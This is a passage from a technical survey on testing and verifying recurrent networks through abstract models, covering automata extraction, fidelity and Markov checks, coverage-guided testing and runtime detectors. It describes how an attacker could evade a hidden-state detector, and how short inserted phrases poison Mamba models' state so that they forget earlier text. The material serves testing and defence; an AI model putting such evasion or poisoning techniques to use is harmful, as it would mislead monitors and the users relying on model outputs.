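The second check measures fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the model and the network give the same output. The model fails if it does no better than always giving the network's most common output.

The abstract model can disagree with the network in two ways, which have different causes. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks that accept or reject sequences of numbers. If the automaton accepts a sequence that the network rejects, the abstraction is too coarse. If the automaton rejects a sequence that the network accepts, it may have been built from too few traces.

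They also describe how an analyst can check, before building an automaton, whether any two recorded sequences have the same input classes throughout but different outputs. If so, the method can't work, because their automata read only the class of each input, such as "negative". The same check would expose a synonym group that contains both "good" and "bad".

On seven standard artificial languages, and on versions of them with numerical inputs, the automata that Slimi and colleagues extracted agreed with the networks on every test sequence. These figures replace earlier ones that were affected by errors in their code. The languages are very simple, and the automata needed at most four states. Theory also gives a reason to expect good results here, since *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a network which robustly learns a language of this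 type must organise its states to match the corresponding automaton. That reason does not apply to film reviews, which have no such automaton behind them. *Neural Induction* changes the network's design and training to make extraction easier, so its method does not help someone who has to test an existing network.

Measured fidelity also depends on the model's input. In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong and colleagues build a probabilistic automaton.

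1. Sort the hidden states into clusters with k-means, and write each training text as a sequence of cluster numbers followed by its label.
2. Arrange these sequences in a tree, where each node is a prefix and records how many texts begin with it.
3. Merge two prefixes if they end in the same cluster and their continuations have similar probabilities.
4. Turn the counts into transition probabilities. If the automaton agrees with the network too rarely, add a cluster and start again.

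To classify a new text, they run the network on it, map each hidden state to its cluster, follow the automaton along that sequence of clusters, and compute which label the automaton is most likely to reach. For one nine-word review, the network visits one cluster three times and the other six times, and the automaton gives "positive" a probability of 0.85.

Keeping the probabilities clearly helps. On short film reviews, these automata agreed with the networks 89% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that keeps only the most frequent moves between clusters. But the average agreement of 94.29% mentioned earlier is easier to reach than it seems, because the automaton follows states that the network has already computed. The network's output depends only on its last hidden state, so the last cluster alone may contain much of the information needed to predict it. The figure therefore doesn't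 show whether the automaton could predict the network's states after a word is changed. To test that, the analyst has to give the automaton only the text and the starting state.

### Error of the robustness estimates

In the third check, the analyst compares the abstract model's robustness estimates with direct measurements. To make these measurements, the analyst samples replacements for words in new texts and runs the network to the step of interest. The abstract model fails if its error is no smaller than that of the baseline suggested earlier, a model with one abstract state.

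The direct measurements are noisy too. In the earlier example with 20 replacements, noise alone added 0.025 to the squared distance that Du and colleagues use. A measured error of 0.03 would mean the model's own error is only about 0.005, so a report should give the number of replacements along with the error.

An average can hide the most important errors. In Marble's example of three film reviews, the estimates were correct on average but missed the one fragile case, so the analyst should also check the largest overestimates.

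### A test of the Markov assumption

A Markov chain uses the same probabilities for every visit to an abstract state. To test whether the network fits this assumption, the analyst splits the moves out of a state by the state that came before it. The table does this, again with invented numbers, for the earlier example, in which 40 of 100 moves out of the negative group N went to the positive group P.

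| State before N | Stayed in N | Moved to P | Share that moved to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 54 | 16 | 23% |
| P | 6 | 24 | 80% |
| Either | 60 | 40 | 40% |

If the previous state made no difference, about 40% of the moves in each row would go to P. The expected counts would be 42 and 28 in the first row, and 18 and 12 in the second. Every observed count is 12 away from its expected value. The chi-squared statistic combines these differences:

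χ² = 12²/42 + 12²/28 + 12²/18 + 12²/12 = 28.6

In a table of this size, chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the Markov assumption clearly fails. A plausible reason is that a review that has just moved from P to N is still close to the boundary, so the next word can easily move it back.

The failure affects the chain's predictions. For a review that has just moved from P to N, the chain gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of staying in N for the next two steps, while the split counts give 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.15.

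Some of the dependence may come from the text, since one word of praise can make another more likely. In an MDP, the analyst can remove much of this effect by running the test separately for each input group. Any remaining dependence suggests that the abstract state contains hidden states that behave differently. The analyst can then split the state or add the previous state to its description.

The test result depends on the amount of data. With the same proportions in a tenth of the data, the statistic would be 2.9 and the test would miss the failure, so a pass means little in a model with one or two observations per transition. With millions of moves, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than the test result. An analyst who tests all 595 states of a model at the 5% level should expect about 30 failures by chance, and there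 can be more because moves from the same text aren't independent. A pass also doesn't rule out dependence on states further back.

The automata of Dong and colleagues offer indirect evidence from trained networks, because their method assigns several states to a cluster that behaves differently in different contexts. With ten clusters and two labels, an automaton needs 13 states if context makes no difference, one for each cluster, one for each label and a start state. The automaton for a GRU trained on balanced parentheses had 13 states. The automaton for a GRU trained on short film reviews had 48, and the one for a GRU trained on longer reviews had 1,505.

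Some of these extra states may not reflect context. The merging rule allows for sampling error with a term proportional to √(log F/F), where F is the number of times a prefix occurs. For a prefix that occurs once, log F is zero, so the rule makes no allowance for error in the least reliable prefixes. Dong and colleagues suspect the algorithm failed to find a concise model for the longer reviews.

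### Learning an automaton by questioning the network

All four checks take place after the analyst has built the model. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead query the network as they build the model. They use L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns a finite automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular sequence belongs to the language, which is determined by whether the network accepts it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a sequence that the automaton gets wrong.

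Nobody can answer the second question exactly, because there are infinitely many sequences to compare. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second model, built by grouping the network's hidden states. They explore this model alongside the automaton, and whenever the two conflict, they run the network to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, they give the sequence to L\* as a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, they split a group as described earlier.

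A less obvious conflict arises when two sequences lead to the same group of hidden states but to different states of the automaton. Every automaton that L\* proposes is the smallest one for its language, so there must be a continuation after which it accepts one sequence and rejects the other. The grouped model classifies both extended sequences the same way, so at least one model is wrong, and running the network on them shows which. This is a targeted version of the Markov test, since it checks whether two histories in the same group have the same future.

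The method found errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an "@". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

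In a second experiment, a GRU trained to recognise balanced parentheses classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. The method still found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. The method also produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested eight deep, whereas random sampling reached a depth of two.

Even when the automaton and the grouped model agree completely, both may differ from the network. In one experiment, the process stopped early with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The process can also fail to finish. For the email network, it proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training data was close to chance, and then ran out of time. Large vocabularies are another obstacle. When Dong and colleagues ran the method on film reviews, it reached their 400-second limit without producing an automaton. On artificial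 languages, however, its agreement with the networks was 3.4 percentage points higher than that of their own method.

### Checking a property and replaying the counterexamples

An analyst checking whether a network satisfies one property may not need an accurate model of everything else the network does. This idea underlies property-directed verification, which Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The analyst writes the property as an automaton that accepts every sequence the network is allowed to accept.

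1. L\* questions the network and proposes a small automaton.
2. A model checker, a program that searches an automaton exhaustively, looks for a sequence that the proposed automaton accepts and the property forbids.
3. If there is one, the network reads it. If the network accepts it, the method has found a real violation and stops. Otherwise the proposed automaton is wrong, and L\* uses the sequence to correct it.
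4. If there is none, the method draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts but the proposed automaton rejects. Any such sequence goes back to L\*. If none turns up, the method reports that the property holds.

A reported violation is certain, because the network has reproduced it. A report that the property holds means that, with confidence of at least 1 − γ, a randomly drawn sequence violates the property with probability below ε. The analyst chooses ε and γ.

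Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on LSTMs that had learned 30 random automata. They checked 138 properties in all, with ε and γ both set to 0.0005 and a ten-minute limit.

| | Random testing | Extract an automaton, then check it | Property-directed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties with a violation found | 122 | 30 | 109 |
| Average time | 92 s | 444 s | 21 s |
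| Average length of a violation | 111 | 7 | 11 |
| Average questions to the network | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |

Extracting an accurate automaton first is clearly the worst choice here. The choice between random testing and property-directed verification is less clear, because random testing found violations of at least 13 properties on which property-directed verification found none. The comparison of times is also unfair to random testing, because its stopping rule requires about 16.6 million sequences to report that a property holds, while the rule in step 4 requires about 16,600 in the first round.

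Short violations are easier to understand. In a test on seven networks that had learned who could have passed an infection to whom, property-directed verification found violations only two people long, which pointed directly to contacts that the networks had got wrong. The violations found by random testing were 13 people long on average.

The automaton can also help find more violations from a known one. One violation was "abcee", and "abce" formed a loop in the automaton. The network violated the property whenever "abce" was repeated, for every count from 1 to 100. For 81 of the 109 violations, repeating a loop produced more than 20 others. An analyst can therefore use loops to find failures on inputs far longer than any recorded.

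The result also depends on how step 4 draws its sequences. An extended version of the work, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), compares three ways to draw them on the same 138 properties, with a five-minute limit. Sampling with the proposed automaton found 109 violations, plain random sampling found 94, and a search guided by the network's scores found 30.

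*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a related method, which learns an automaton for the sequences on which the network violates a property. If the automaton is empty, the probability of a violation has a proven upper bound. If not, the method also returns sequences on which the network really does violate the property. Its guarantees are better than those from learning a model of the network first and then checking the model.

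### The limits of the statistical guarantee

The guarantee in property-directed verification covers sequences drawn from a particular distribution. By default, every letter is equally likely, and the sequence has the same chance of ending at each position. Real inputs rarely follow this default distribution, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues define a network as robust around a word if the misjudged words near it have a total probability below ε, which they set to 0.01. They measure this probability over words of every length, and most of the words they test have between 50 and 500 letters. About 2.4 million words differ from a given 50-letter word of a's and b's in at most five places. Under the default distribution, their total probability is at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so a network that misjudged all of them would still count as robust around that word.

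The remedy is to draw words only from the neighbourhood, as the random-testing baselines do. An ε of 0.01 then means that the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the neighbours. This bound is useful for describing random errors, but it still allows more than 23,000 adversarial examples around a single word.

### Errors that spoil a ranking and errors that spoil a safety claim

An analyst who uses an abstract model only to decide which inputs to examine first can tolerate a lot of error. If every robustness estimate is 0.1 too high, the order doesn't change. Errors that differ between abstract states can change the order, but as long as the analyst runs the network on the chosen inputs, the only harm is wasted tests.

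Ranking doesn't require high fidelity either. Dong and colleagues ranked film reviews by how strongly the automaton favoured the network's label, expecting adversarial texts to score low. On the longer reviews, with eight clusters, a randomly chosen adversarial text scored lower than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 93% of the time. This figure wasn't clearly related to the automaton's fidelity as they varied the number of clusters.

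Missed transitions can make a ranking less accurate if the fragile inputs are the ones that cause them. The analyst can reduce this problem by treating an input with a missed transition as unexamined and moving it up the list, because a default score could leave a fragile input too low to be noticed.

Transitions that the network can make but the model lacks invalidate a safety claim, because a property can hold in the model just because the dangerous transition is missing, as with the people counter. Extra transitions in the model only cause false alarms, which the analyst can discard after running the network. Even a low rate of missed transitions is too high for a safety claim. If the model misses one transition in a thousand, independently of the others, about 23% of 256-word reviews contain at least one missed transition.

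Overestimates of robustness also invalidate such a claim for the same reason, as does a failure of the Markov assumption that makes a dangerous path look less likely than it is. Passing all four checks makes these errors less likely on inputs like those tested but can't rule them out on other inputs, so a safety claim still needs a certificate or a proof that no move is missing.

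## Using abstract states to choose tests and flag inputs

An abstract model with missing transitions can't support a safety claim, but it can still help a tester decide what to test next. The tester can check how many of the model's abstract states and transitions a set of tests has reached. The tester can also compare a new input's trace with the traces of trusted inputs, and flag the input if its trace has little in common with theirs.

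### Five coverage measures

In *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues define five coverage measures on their Markov chain. Let M be the set of abstract states that the training data visits, and T the set that the tests visit. Then

state coverage = |T ∩ M| / |M|

where the bars stand for the number of states in a set. Transition coverage has the same formula, with transitions in place of states.

Two weighted versions count some states or transitions more heavily. By default, a state's weight is its share of the distinct hidden states in the recordings, and a transition's weight is its probability in the chain.

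The fifth measure concerns the region beyond the training data. Let Bₙ be the set of cells that the training data never visits but that lie within n steps of a cell it does visit. Then

n-step boundary coverage = |T ∩ Bₙ| / |Bₙ|

The chain built earlier from three short reviews has four states, A to D, and six transitions. Suppose the only test is the review "dull but good", whose trace is A → A → C → D. It visits three of the four states and makes three of the six transitions, so state coverage is 75% and transition coverage is 50%. It misses state B and the transitions A → B, B → D and D → C. Weighted state coverage is 90%, because B contains only one of the ten distinct hidden states.

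Boundary coverage is 0, because the review stays inside the four cells. Eight unvisited cells border these four, so a test that entered one of the eight would score 1/8 for n = 1. For n = 3 there are 36 boundary cells, so the same test would score 1/36. Full boundary coverage may be impossible, because an LSTM's hidden state is bounded and may be unable to reach some of the outer cells.

None of the five measures counts a new transition between two known states. The people counter's abstract model lacked only the transition from 5 back to 5. A test with six arrivals makes this transition but reaches no new state, so it gets no credit, even though adding five departures would make it fail. A tester should separately log transitions that are missing from the model.

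In *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues also propose measuring how many pairs of abstract state and input the tests cover. The three training reviews contain eight such pairs, and "dull but good" covers three of them, so its coverage is 37.5%. The published formula also counts pairs that occur only in the tests, so the result can exceed 100%. Du and colleagues evaluated only state coverage in their experiments.

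### The test loop

Coverage can also steer the search for new tests. The loop in *DeepStellar* works as follows.

1. Start with a queue of inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Pick an input from the queue and change it in a way that should leave the right answer the same, for example by rotating an image slightly.
3. Run the network on the changed input and record the trace.
4. If the answer is wrong, save the input as a failure.
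5. If the answer is right and the input raises coverage, add it to the queue so that later rounds can change it further. Otherwise, discard it.

Step 5 lets the loop find behaviour that random changes to the original inputs would rarely trigger. If the people counter stopped at 50 instead of 5, the shortest failing test would have 51 arrivals followed by 50 departures, and a random sequence of 101 events would almost never match that. But the loop can keep each test that reaches a higher count and add one more arrival to it.

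The drawback is that changes accumulate. After several rounds, a digit may be so distorted that its original label no longer applies, and the apparent failure is then the tester's mistake. Du and colleagues use eight kinds of change for speech, and they reduce this risk by letting a sequence of changes alter the recording's volume, speed and clarity at most once each.

Twelve hours of this loop, starting from 100 recordings, raised state coverage of DeepSpeech 0.3.0 from 26.1% to 43.2% with ten intervals per component, and from 5.5% to 28.4% with a hundred. The experiment did not include random testing for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the guidance.

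### Six hours on handwritten digits

*DeepStellar* does include that comparison. Du and colleagues started with 100 images of digits that both an LSTM and a GRU classified correctly, and built chains with k = 3 and m = 10. They guided the loop first by state coverage, then by transition coverage, and compared both with random testing and with DeepTest, which uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network. Each run lasted six hours, and the table gives averages over five runs.

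| | State guidance | Transition guidance | Random testing | DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, failing inputs | 87,596 | 41,614 | 2,219 | 300 |
| LSTM, state coverage | 97.8% | 97.8% | 86.2% | 65.4% |
| LSTM, transition coverage | 53.4% | 96.4% | 73.9% | 26.2% |
| GRU, failing inputs | 69,777 | 35,228 | 19,738 | 244 |
| GRU, state coverage | 95.9% | 96.0% | 88.8% | 69.0% |
| GRU, transition coverage | 42.8% | 93.9% | 71.8% | 21.3% |

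Both kinds of guidance found more failures than random testing on both networks, but the size of the advantage is much less certain. State guidance found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU. Most of this difference arises because random testing found nine times as many failures on the GRU as on the LSTM, although the two networks are equally accurate and random testing covered similar shares of their states. Du and colleagues don't explain the gap or report how much the five runs varied.

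Coverage doesn't explain the number of failures either. Transition guidance reached the highest coverage overall but found only about half as many failures as state guidance. Random testing covered more transitions than state guidance but found far fewer failures.

The size of the queue may explain part of this. The LSTM's chain has only 632 states and 6,186 transitions, so state guidance soon runs out of new states and then keeps changing the same few inputs. If some of these are close to a decision boundary, they will produce many failures. The 87,596 failing inputs come from 100 images, an average of 876 per image. Two images that differ only in their noise count as two failures, so the number of distinct weaknesses could be much smaller.

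Guided inputs may also be more distorted than random ones because the queue lets changes build up. Du and colleagues don't say whether random testing could build on its own earlier changes. A fairer comparison would cap the total change to each image and count how many of the 100 originals each method turned into a failure.

They also tried inverted weights, intended to emphasise rarely visited states and transitions. On the LSTM, the inverted state measure was about 10.2% of ordinary state coverage for every method in the table, and the inverted transition measure matched ordinary transition coverage to within 0.01 percentage points. The inverted measures therefore added almost no information, probably because the inversion gave nearly every state or transition the same weight.

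### Coverage also rises on mildly altered inputs

For coverage to guide a search for failures, failing inputs should raise it more than harmless ones. Du and colleagues tested this on DeepSpeech 0.1.1. They measured the coverage of 100 ordinary recordings, then added either 1,100 mildly altered versions or 1,100 adversarial versions that made the network transcribe one of 11 chosen commands.

| Measure and grid | 100 originals | With mild changes | With adversarial versions |
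|---|---|---|---|
| States, k = 3, m = 10 | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| States, k = 6, m = 10 | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| States, k = 6, m = 20 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Transitions, k = 3, m = 10 | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Transitions, k = 6, m = 10 | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Transitions, k = 6, m = 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

On the coarsest grid, mild changes raised state coverage as much as attacks did. With six components, the attacks raised it more. But the attacks also made the network produce 11 different commands from every recording, while the mild changes left the transcripts mostly unchanged. The extra coverage may come more from this variety than from the errors in the transcripts.

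The corresponding test on digits is harder to interpret because it has no such control. It compares 100 ordinary images with the same images plus 10,000 adversarial ones, and adding 10,000 images of any kind would probably raise coverage.

### Flagging suspicious inputs at run time

The same abstract states can help to detect attacks on a running system. Du and colleagues measure the similarity of two inputs x and y by the Jaccard index, the number of abstract states that both visit divided by the number that at least one visits:

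similarity(x, y) = |Sₓ ∩ S_y| / |Sₓ ∪ S_y|

A second version of the similarity measure compares transitions instead of states, and it can give a very different result. In the small chain, "good but slow" visits A, B, C and D, and "slow but good" visits A, C and D, so their state similarity is 3/4. They share no transitions, so their transition similarity is 0.

To check an input, the detector compares its trace with the traces of reference inputs that get the same answer from the network, and averages the similarities. The trace of an altered image of a 5 that the network classifies as a 3 should differ from the traces of genuine 3s. A simple classifier, trained on ordinary and adversarial examples, sets the threshold below which the detector flags an input.

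For digits, the references are 50 training images of each digit. For speech, a text-to-speech system reads the network's transcript aloud, and the network then processes this clean recording. If the original recording contained those words, the two traces should be similar. This method provides a reference for any sentence, but it requires generating a new recording and running the network twice for each input.

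Du and colleagues evaluate the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. The best result for speech was 89%, from state similarity with k = 3 and m = 10. For the digit LSTM, the best results were 97% against FGSM, a simple gradient attack, and 93% against each of two stronger attacks.

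These results depend heavily on the grid. For speech, 13 of the 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure scored within about half a percentage point of chance, including nearly all of the finest grids. Even similar recordings probably share few cells on a very fine grid, so every input looks suspicious. The digit LSTM was less sensitive to the grid, with a lowest score of 73%. Its best results came from grids with 80 intervals, but with three components that setting made the speech detector useless. The best figures are also somewhat optimistic because Du and colleagues picked them from the test results, so an analyst should choose the grid on separate data.

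Another weakness of the speech test is that its attacks started from the same 100 recordings as the training attacks, although its three target commands were absent from the training set. Performance could be lower on attacks that start from new recordings.

The paper calls the 89% and 97% figures "accuracy", but they are AUROC values, which measure something different. If the scores of ordinary and adversarial inputs followed bell curves of equal width, and both kinds of input were equally common, an AUROC of 89% would correspond to an accuracy of about 81%, and 97% to about 90%.

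Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in the tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the user.

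All the attacks that Du and colleagues report aimed only to change the network's answer, so the detector's results don't cover an attacker who also tries to evade it. Such an attacker, with access to the network, could push the hidden states towards those of a reference input, which would raise the similarity. This extra condition might make attacks harder to find or require larger changes, but the experiments didn't measure either effect.

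A run-time monitor can also look for ordinary mistakes. The error predictor in *DeepCover* uses six features of an input's path through the state machine, including the number of new states and transitions, the average probability of the transitions, and how often training inputs that ended in the same state received the same label. Unlike the detectors in *DeepStellar*, it counts new transitions directly. Its AUROC for predicting errors exceeded 80% on digits and short spoken commands.

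### Coverage from gates and hidden states

A tester can also define coverage without building an abstract model. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of testRNN, uses three coverage measures for LSTMs.

- Boundary coverage requires extreme values. For example, at each step, some test should bring the average of the forget gate close to its highest value on the training data.
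- Step-wise coverage requires a large change in the hidden state at each step. In their film review network, "like", "horrible" and "fun" cause larger changes than "movie" or "had".
- Temporal coverage requires different strings of symbols, as described earlier. To limit their number, the experiments divide the stretch of steps into five segments and give each segment's average one of three symbols, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible strings.

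These measures show how far a test is from meeting a requirement. If a gate's average has to reach 0.8 and the best test so far reaches 0.7, the search can keep that test and try to close the gap. Huang and colleagues do this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes the most promising tests. The loop in *DeepStellar* only checks whether a test reaches something new. *testRNN*, as first described, deliberately did not use the measures as targets, to prevent "gaming against criteria".

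Requirements for a particular step suit images better than text, as do requirements for the layers of an unrolled network. In the film review network, every input takes up 500 steps, and the measures cover only steps 400 to 500.

*RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) defines two other measures. Cell state coverage divides the range of an LSTM's cell state into five sections and measures how much of the state falls in each. Hidden state coverage is meant to measure how many numbers in the hidden state are at some point the largest in their vector, on the grounds that the largest number often determines the predicted word.

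The published formula for hidden state coverage doesn't do this. It counts each hidden vector separately for every input and divides by the total number of values. Apart from ties, each vector has exactly one largest number, so a network with 200 numbers in its state would score 1/200 on any set of tests. Anyone who reproduces the measure should count each position in the network once, however many inputs reach it.

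RNN-Test combines coverage with an attack. In an LSTM, a higher previous hidden state or cell state normally goes with a higher new hidden state. The attack uses gradients to change the input so that the previous hidden state and cell state rise while the new hidden state falls, which pushes the network into unusual behaviour. A second term in the attack's objective rewards states that are close to being covered. The table shows results on 20 recordings with DeepSpeech 0.1.1. A changed recording counts as a success if it lowers the network's performance.

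| Search method | Success rate | Reported word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 5.50 |
| Random noise | 41% | 5.35 |
| Neuron coverage alone | 10% | 5.45 |
| Hidden state coverage alone | 40% | 5.65 |
| Cell state coverage alone | 55% | 5.35 |
| Gradient attack based on FGSM | 90% | 6.65 |
| The same attack with cell state coverage | 90% | 6.80 |
| RNN-Test with hidden state coverage | 100% | 8.10 |

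Hidden state coverage alone did no better than random noise. Cell state coverage succeeded more often, but the average error rate was slightly lower than on the original recordings. Adding it to the gradient attack did not change the success rate, so the strong result in the last row is probably due more to the attack than to coverage. On a spelling corrector, however, cell state coverage alone had the highest success rate, 78%, compared with 74% for the gradient attack.

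A third test used a language model, which predicts the next word in a text. The results are harder to interpret as faults. One altered input replaces "black Monday" with "black $", and the model then predicts the text much less well, but a good language model should assign such a text a low probability.

Guo and colleagues also compare RNN-Test with testRNN on digit classifiers. They quote testRNN's own results of 26 failures in 2,000 tests with random changes and 63 with targeted ones. The average size of the changes also rose from 1.05 to 4.03 with targeting, which may account for the increase in failures. RNN-Test produced a failure for 348 of 500 images with hidden state coverage and for 279 with cell state coverage. But the two tools ran on different networks, and RNN-Test follows gradients until it finds a failure, so the comparison mainly confirms that a gradient attack finds more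 adversarial examples than a coverage-guided search.

### Whether recurrent coverage predicts faults

These experiments show that some guided searches find many failures, but they don't show whether test sets with higher coverage tend to contain more failures. Guo and colleagues examined this question on their three main networks and found weak positive or even negative correlations between coverage and the loss of performance, though they omit the figures. Coverage also varied by less than five percentage points between methods whose success rates differed widely. This evidence is notable because the researchers had proposed coverage measures of their own.

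*DeepCover*, from a separate group, reports a more favourable result. For six new measures and five earlier ones, it compares the network's accuracy on inputs that reach the covered areas with its overall accuracy, and finds significant differences. The new measures focus on the final state, which matters most for a classifier's answer. One counts tests that end in an abstract state where no training input ended.

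This suggests that testers should look first at inputs with unusual final states. It doesn't show that raising a test suite's coverage reveals more faults, since a suite can reach many new areas without containing the inputs that fail there. The networks were also small, with 64 recurrent units per layer, and their accuracies were above 95%.

Broader studies of deep networks are less encouraging. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that improving coverage does not help improve robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with faults in 210 configurations (six model and dataset pairs, seven measures and five test set sizes) and found that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. Neither study focused on recurrent measures,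 but together with the 2026 results on language models described earlier, they make it unwise to assume, without a direct test, that recurrent coverage predicts faults.

To run such a test on the network in question, an analyst can first collect a large pool of ordinary and altered inputs with known correct answers. The analyst then draws several hundred test sets from the pool, measures the coverage of each and counts its distinct failures. The sets should be the same size because larger sets tend to have both higher coverage and more failures. They should also contain the same proportion of altered inputs, since alterations can raise both figures.

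Huang and colleagues argue that the purpose of coverage is to make tests varied while keeping them close to real inputs, so it can be useful even if it doesn't track adversarial examples. Their results support the claim about variety. When all the original inputs came from one class, coverage stayed low even after thousands of generated tests, and it rose when they started from more classes. A tester who already has labels could get some of this variety just by including every class, so coverage is most useful for differences that the labels don't capture.

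### When to measure coverage

Coverage is most useful for finding behaviour that the tests have missed. The analyst can list the abstract states that the training data reaches often but the tests never reach, then look up the training inputs that lead there. If they are long reviews with a change of opinion near the end, the test set needs more of those. This works even if coverage does not correlate with faults, because the analyst reads the inputs and judges whether they matter. States that only one or two training inputs reach are less informative, especially on a fine grid.

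Guided testing is worth trying when failures take a long time to build up, as in the people counter. It is also worth trying when gradients are unavailable or when realistic changes, such as background noise, are hard to express as a small numerical distance. A gradient attack is the better first choice for testing small numerical changes to the input when the network's weights are available.

High coverage does not show that a network is robust. A single visit covers an abstract state, even though that state may contain both robust and fragile hidden states. In Marble's example, "I like this movie" and the more fragile "We like this movie" pass through the same abstract state, so testing only the first covers the state but leaves the second untested. In the digit experiment, two test suites for the same LSTM both reached 97.8% state coverage, but one contained 87,596 failures and the other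 41,614. A test report should therefore present coverage as a description of the tests, and state separately which changes the analyst tried, how large they were and how many of the original inputs failed.

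## Applying the analysis to state-space models, language models and agents

The methods described so far come from research on recurrent networks, most of which had a few hundred or a few thousand numbers in their state. Newer systems also carry a state from one step to the next, but it is much larger, and agents keep part of it outside the network.

| System | What it carries from step to step | What an analyst can record |
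|---|---|---|
| State-space model | A fixed set of numbers in every layer | All of it, given the weights |
| Transformer that generates text | Stored vectors for every earlier token (a word or part of one) | All of it, given the weights, though many methods record only the newest token's vectors |
| Agent | The text so far, plus files, databases and anything else its tools can change | Actions and their results, even without the weights |

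### A passage that erases what came before it

The procedure in *DeepStellar* also applies to a state-space model such as Mamba, because each layer applies the same update at every token. An analyst can also save the state before a word, try replacements for that word and continue from the saved state, as in *Marble*. The main obstacle is the size of the state. Mamba-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, keeps about 5.2 million numbers in its state. Recording them at every token of the 25,000 film reviews used with *Marble* would take about 67 terabytes, assuming one token per word and two bytes per number. The analyst therefore has to record only a few layers or a summary of the state.

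Because the state has a fixed size, new material can also displace old material. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that certain short phrases make a Mamba model lose much of what it has already read. In the test, the model reads abstracts of scientific papers, then one of these phrases, then other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstracts. The table converts the paper's scores into percentages of correct answers, averaged over seven phrases in ordinary language. Guessing would give 50%.

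| Model | Type | Without a phrase | With a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 51.7 | 52.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, trained to follow instructions | 100 | 99.9 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, trained to follow instructions | 100 | 99.9 |

Mamba lost more than half of its margin over guessing. Pythia started with almost no margin, so it is of little use as a comparison even though it matches Mamba in size and training data. SmolLM3 kept its near-perfect score, but it was trained to follow instructions and the Mamba model was not, so recurrence may not explain the whole difference. With 240 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so differences between individual phrases mean little.

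Although seven-eighths of Jamba's layers are Mamba layers, the ordinary phrases barely affected it, perhaps because its attention layers can look up the earlier text. But phrases that Le Mercier and colleagues optimised with access to a model's internals made Jamba collapse, while pure transformers held up. Those phrases target a recurrent state, so this result doesn't show how robust a transformer would be to phrases optimised against it.

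An instruction can't restore information that the state no longer contains. A reminder to focus on the first abstracts, placed just before the questions, raised Mamba's accuracy after a phrase to 58%, compared with 64% with the same reminder and no phrase.

A tester of a state-space model should therefore include inserted phrases in the perturbation set and check the output hundreds of words later. Marble's 0-step estimate, which changes one word and checks the next output, would miss this failure. Xie and Alanwar's certificates for Mamba cover synonym swaps, so they don't rule it out either. Recording may help more, because Le Mercier and colleagues found that the size of the activations in a narrow band of layers correlates almost perfectly with the model's failures. A monitor could watch those layers instead of all 5.2 million numbers.

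### The growing state of a transformer

A transformer has no recurrent update, but it does carry a state when it generates text. For each token, every attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector, which it uses when processing later tokens. These stored vectors are the state sᵢ in the function f. Processing the next token xᵢ adds its keys and values to give sᵢ₊₁, and the output yᵢ is a probability for every token that could follow. *How to Tame Your LLM* (2025) defines a language model similarly, with an operator that maps the current state and an input to the next state. The input can come from a user or from the model's own output.

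This state grows with every token, so the exact state never repeats within a text. Pythia-2.8b stores 163,840 numbers per token, so its state is as large as Mamba-2.8b's after 32 tokens and 64 times as large at its limit of 2,048 tokens. This growth is why a transformer can still look up a passage that a state-space model has lost.

A second difference is that a language model takes the tokens it generates as inputs, whereas a review classifier gets every input from the text. The model usually draws each token at random from its output probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different traces. An analyst needs several answers to each prompt to see how much the traces vary.

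### Attaching truthfulness to abstract states

In 2023, Song and colleagues applied the approach from DeepStellar to language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, in a framework called LUNA.

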